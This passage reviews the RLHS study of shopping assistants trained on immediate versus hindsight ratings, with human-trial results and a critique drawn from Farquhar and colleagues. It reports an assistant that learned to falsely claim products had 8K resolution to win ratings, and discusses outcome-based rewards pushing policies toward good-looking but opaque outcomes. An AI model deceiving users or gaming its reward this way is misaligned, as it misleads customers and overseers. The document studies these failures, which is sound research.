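The case for rewarding later results is that flattery often looks worse once the user has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) trained shopping assistants on this principle. A language model plays a customer who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and has to ask the assistant which of three products has it. In ordinary training, the simulated customer compares two such conversations as soon as they end. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the customer compares them only after deciding whether to buy and learning whether the product meets the requirement.

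With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to the customer fell. The assistant learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when they didn't. With ratings given in hindsight, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the assistant. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

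| Result | Immediate ratings in training | Hindsight in training |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a reward model trained on them would have learned little about scoring the honest assistant higher. The study is the most direct evidence from people that ratings given after an outcome can discourage misleading answers. The setting was very favourable, though, because the researchers assigned the requirement, each product either met it or didn't, and participants chose from fixed questions with prepared answers.

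Hindsight helped because the assistant's words couldn't change whether the television had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues' argument relies on the outcome being separate from the conversation, and they suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt when a language model simulates the outcome. Many conversations have no comparable fact to reveal. Most users in Sharma and colleagues' data who had acted on false beliefs still held them, so asking again a week later might produce the same high rating. For a student, testing them later on new problems would be a better measure than asking them then whether the lesson had helped.

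Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and disagree with using its approach for future, more capable systems. They accept that hindsight can reduce flattery in a single reply, but argue that any reward based on outcomes encourages the policy to produce good-looking outcomes in ways the overseer doesn't understand. For shopping advice, the trial with people is stronger evidence than the gridworld experiment with a camera. But the trial provides little evidence about the longer-term concern, because participants had at most two rounds of questions and the assistant had little opportunity to plan.

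Developers can also use hindsight ratings for testing but not as a training reward. In the shopping trial, the regret rate showed a difference between two assistants that the first ratings did not show. However, developers who repeatedly choose the version with the least regret still select for whatever lowers the regret rate.
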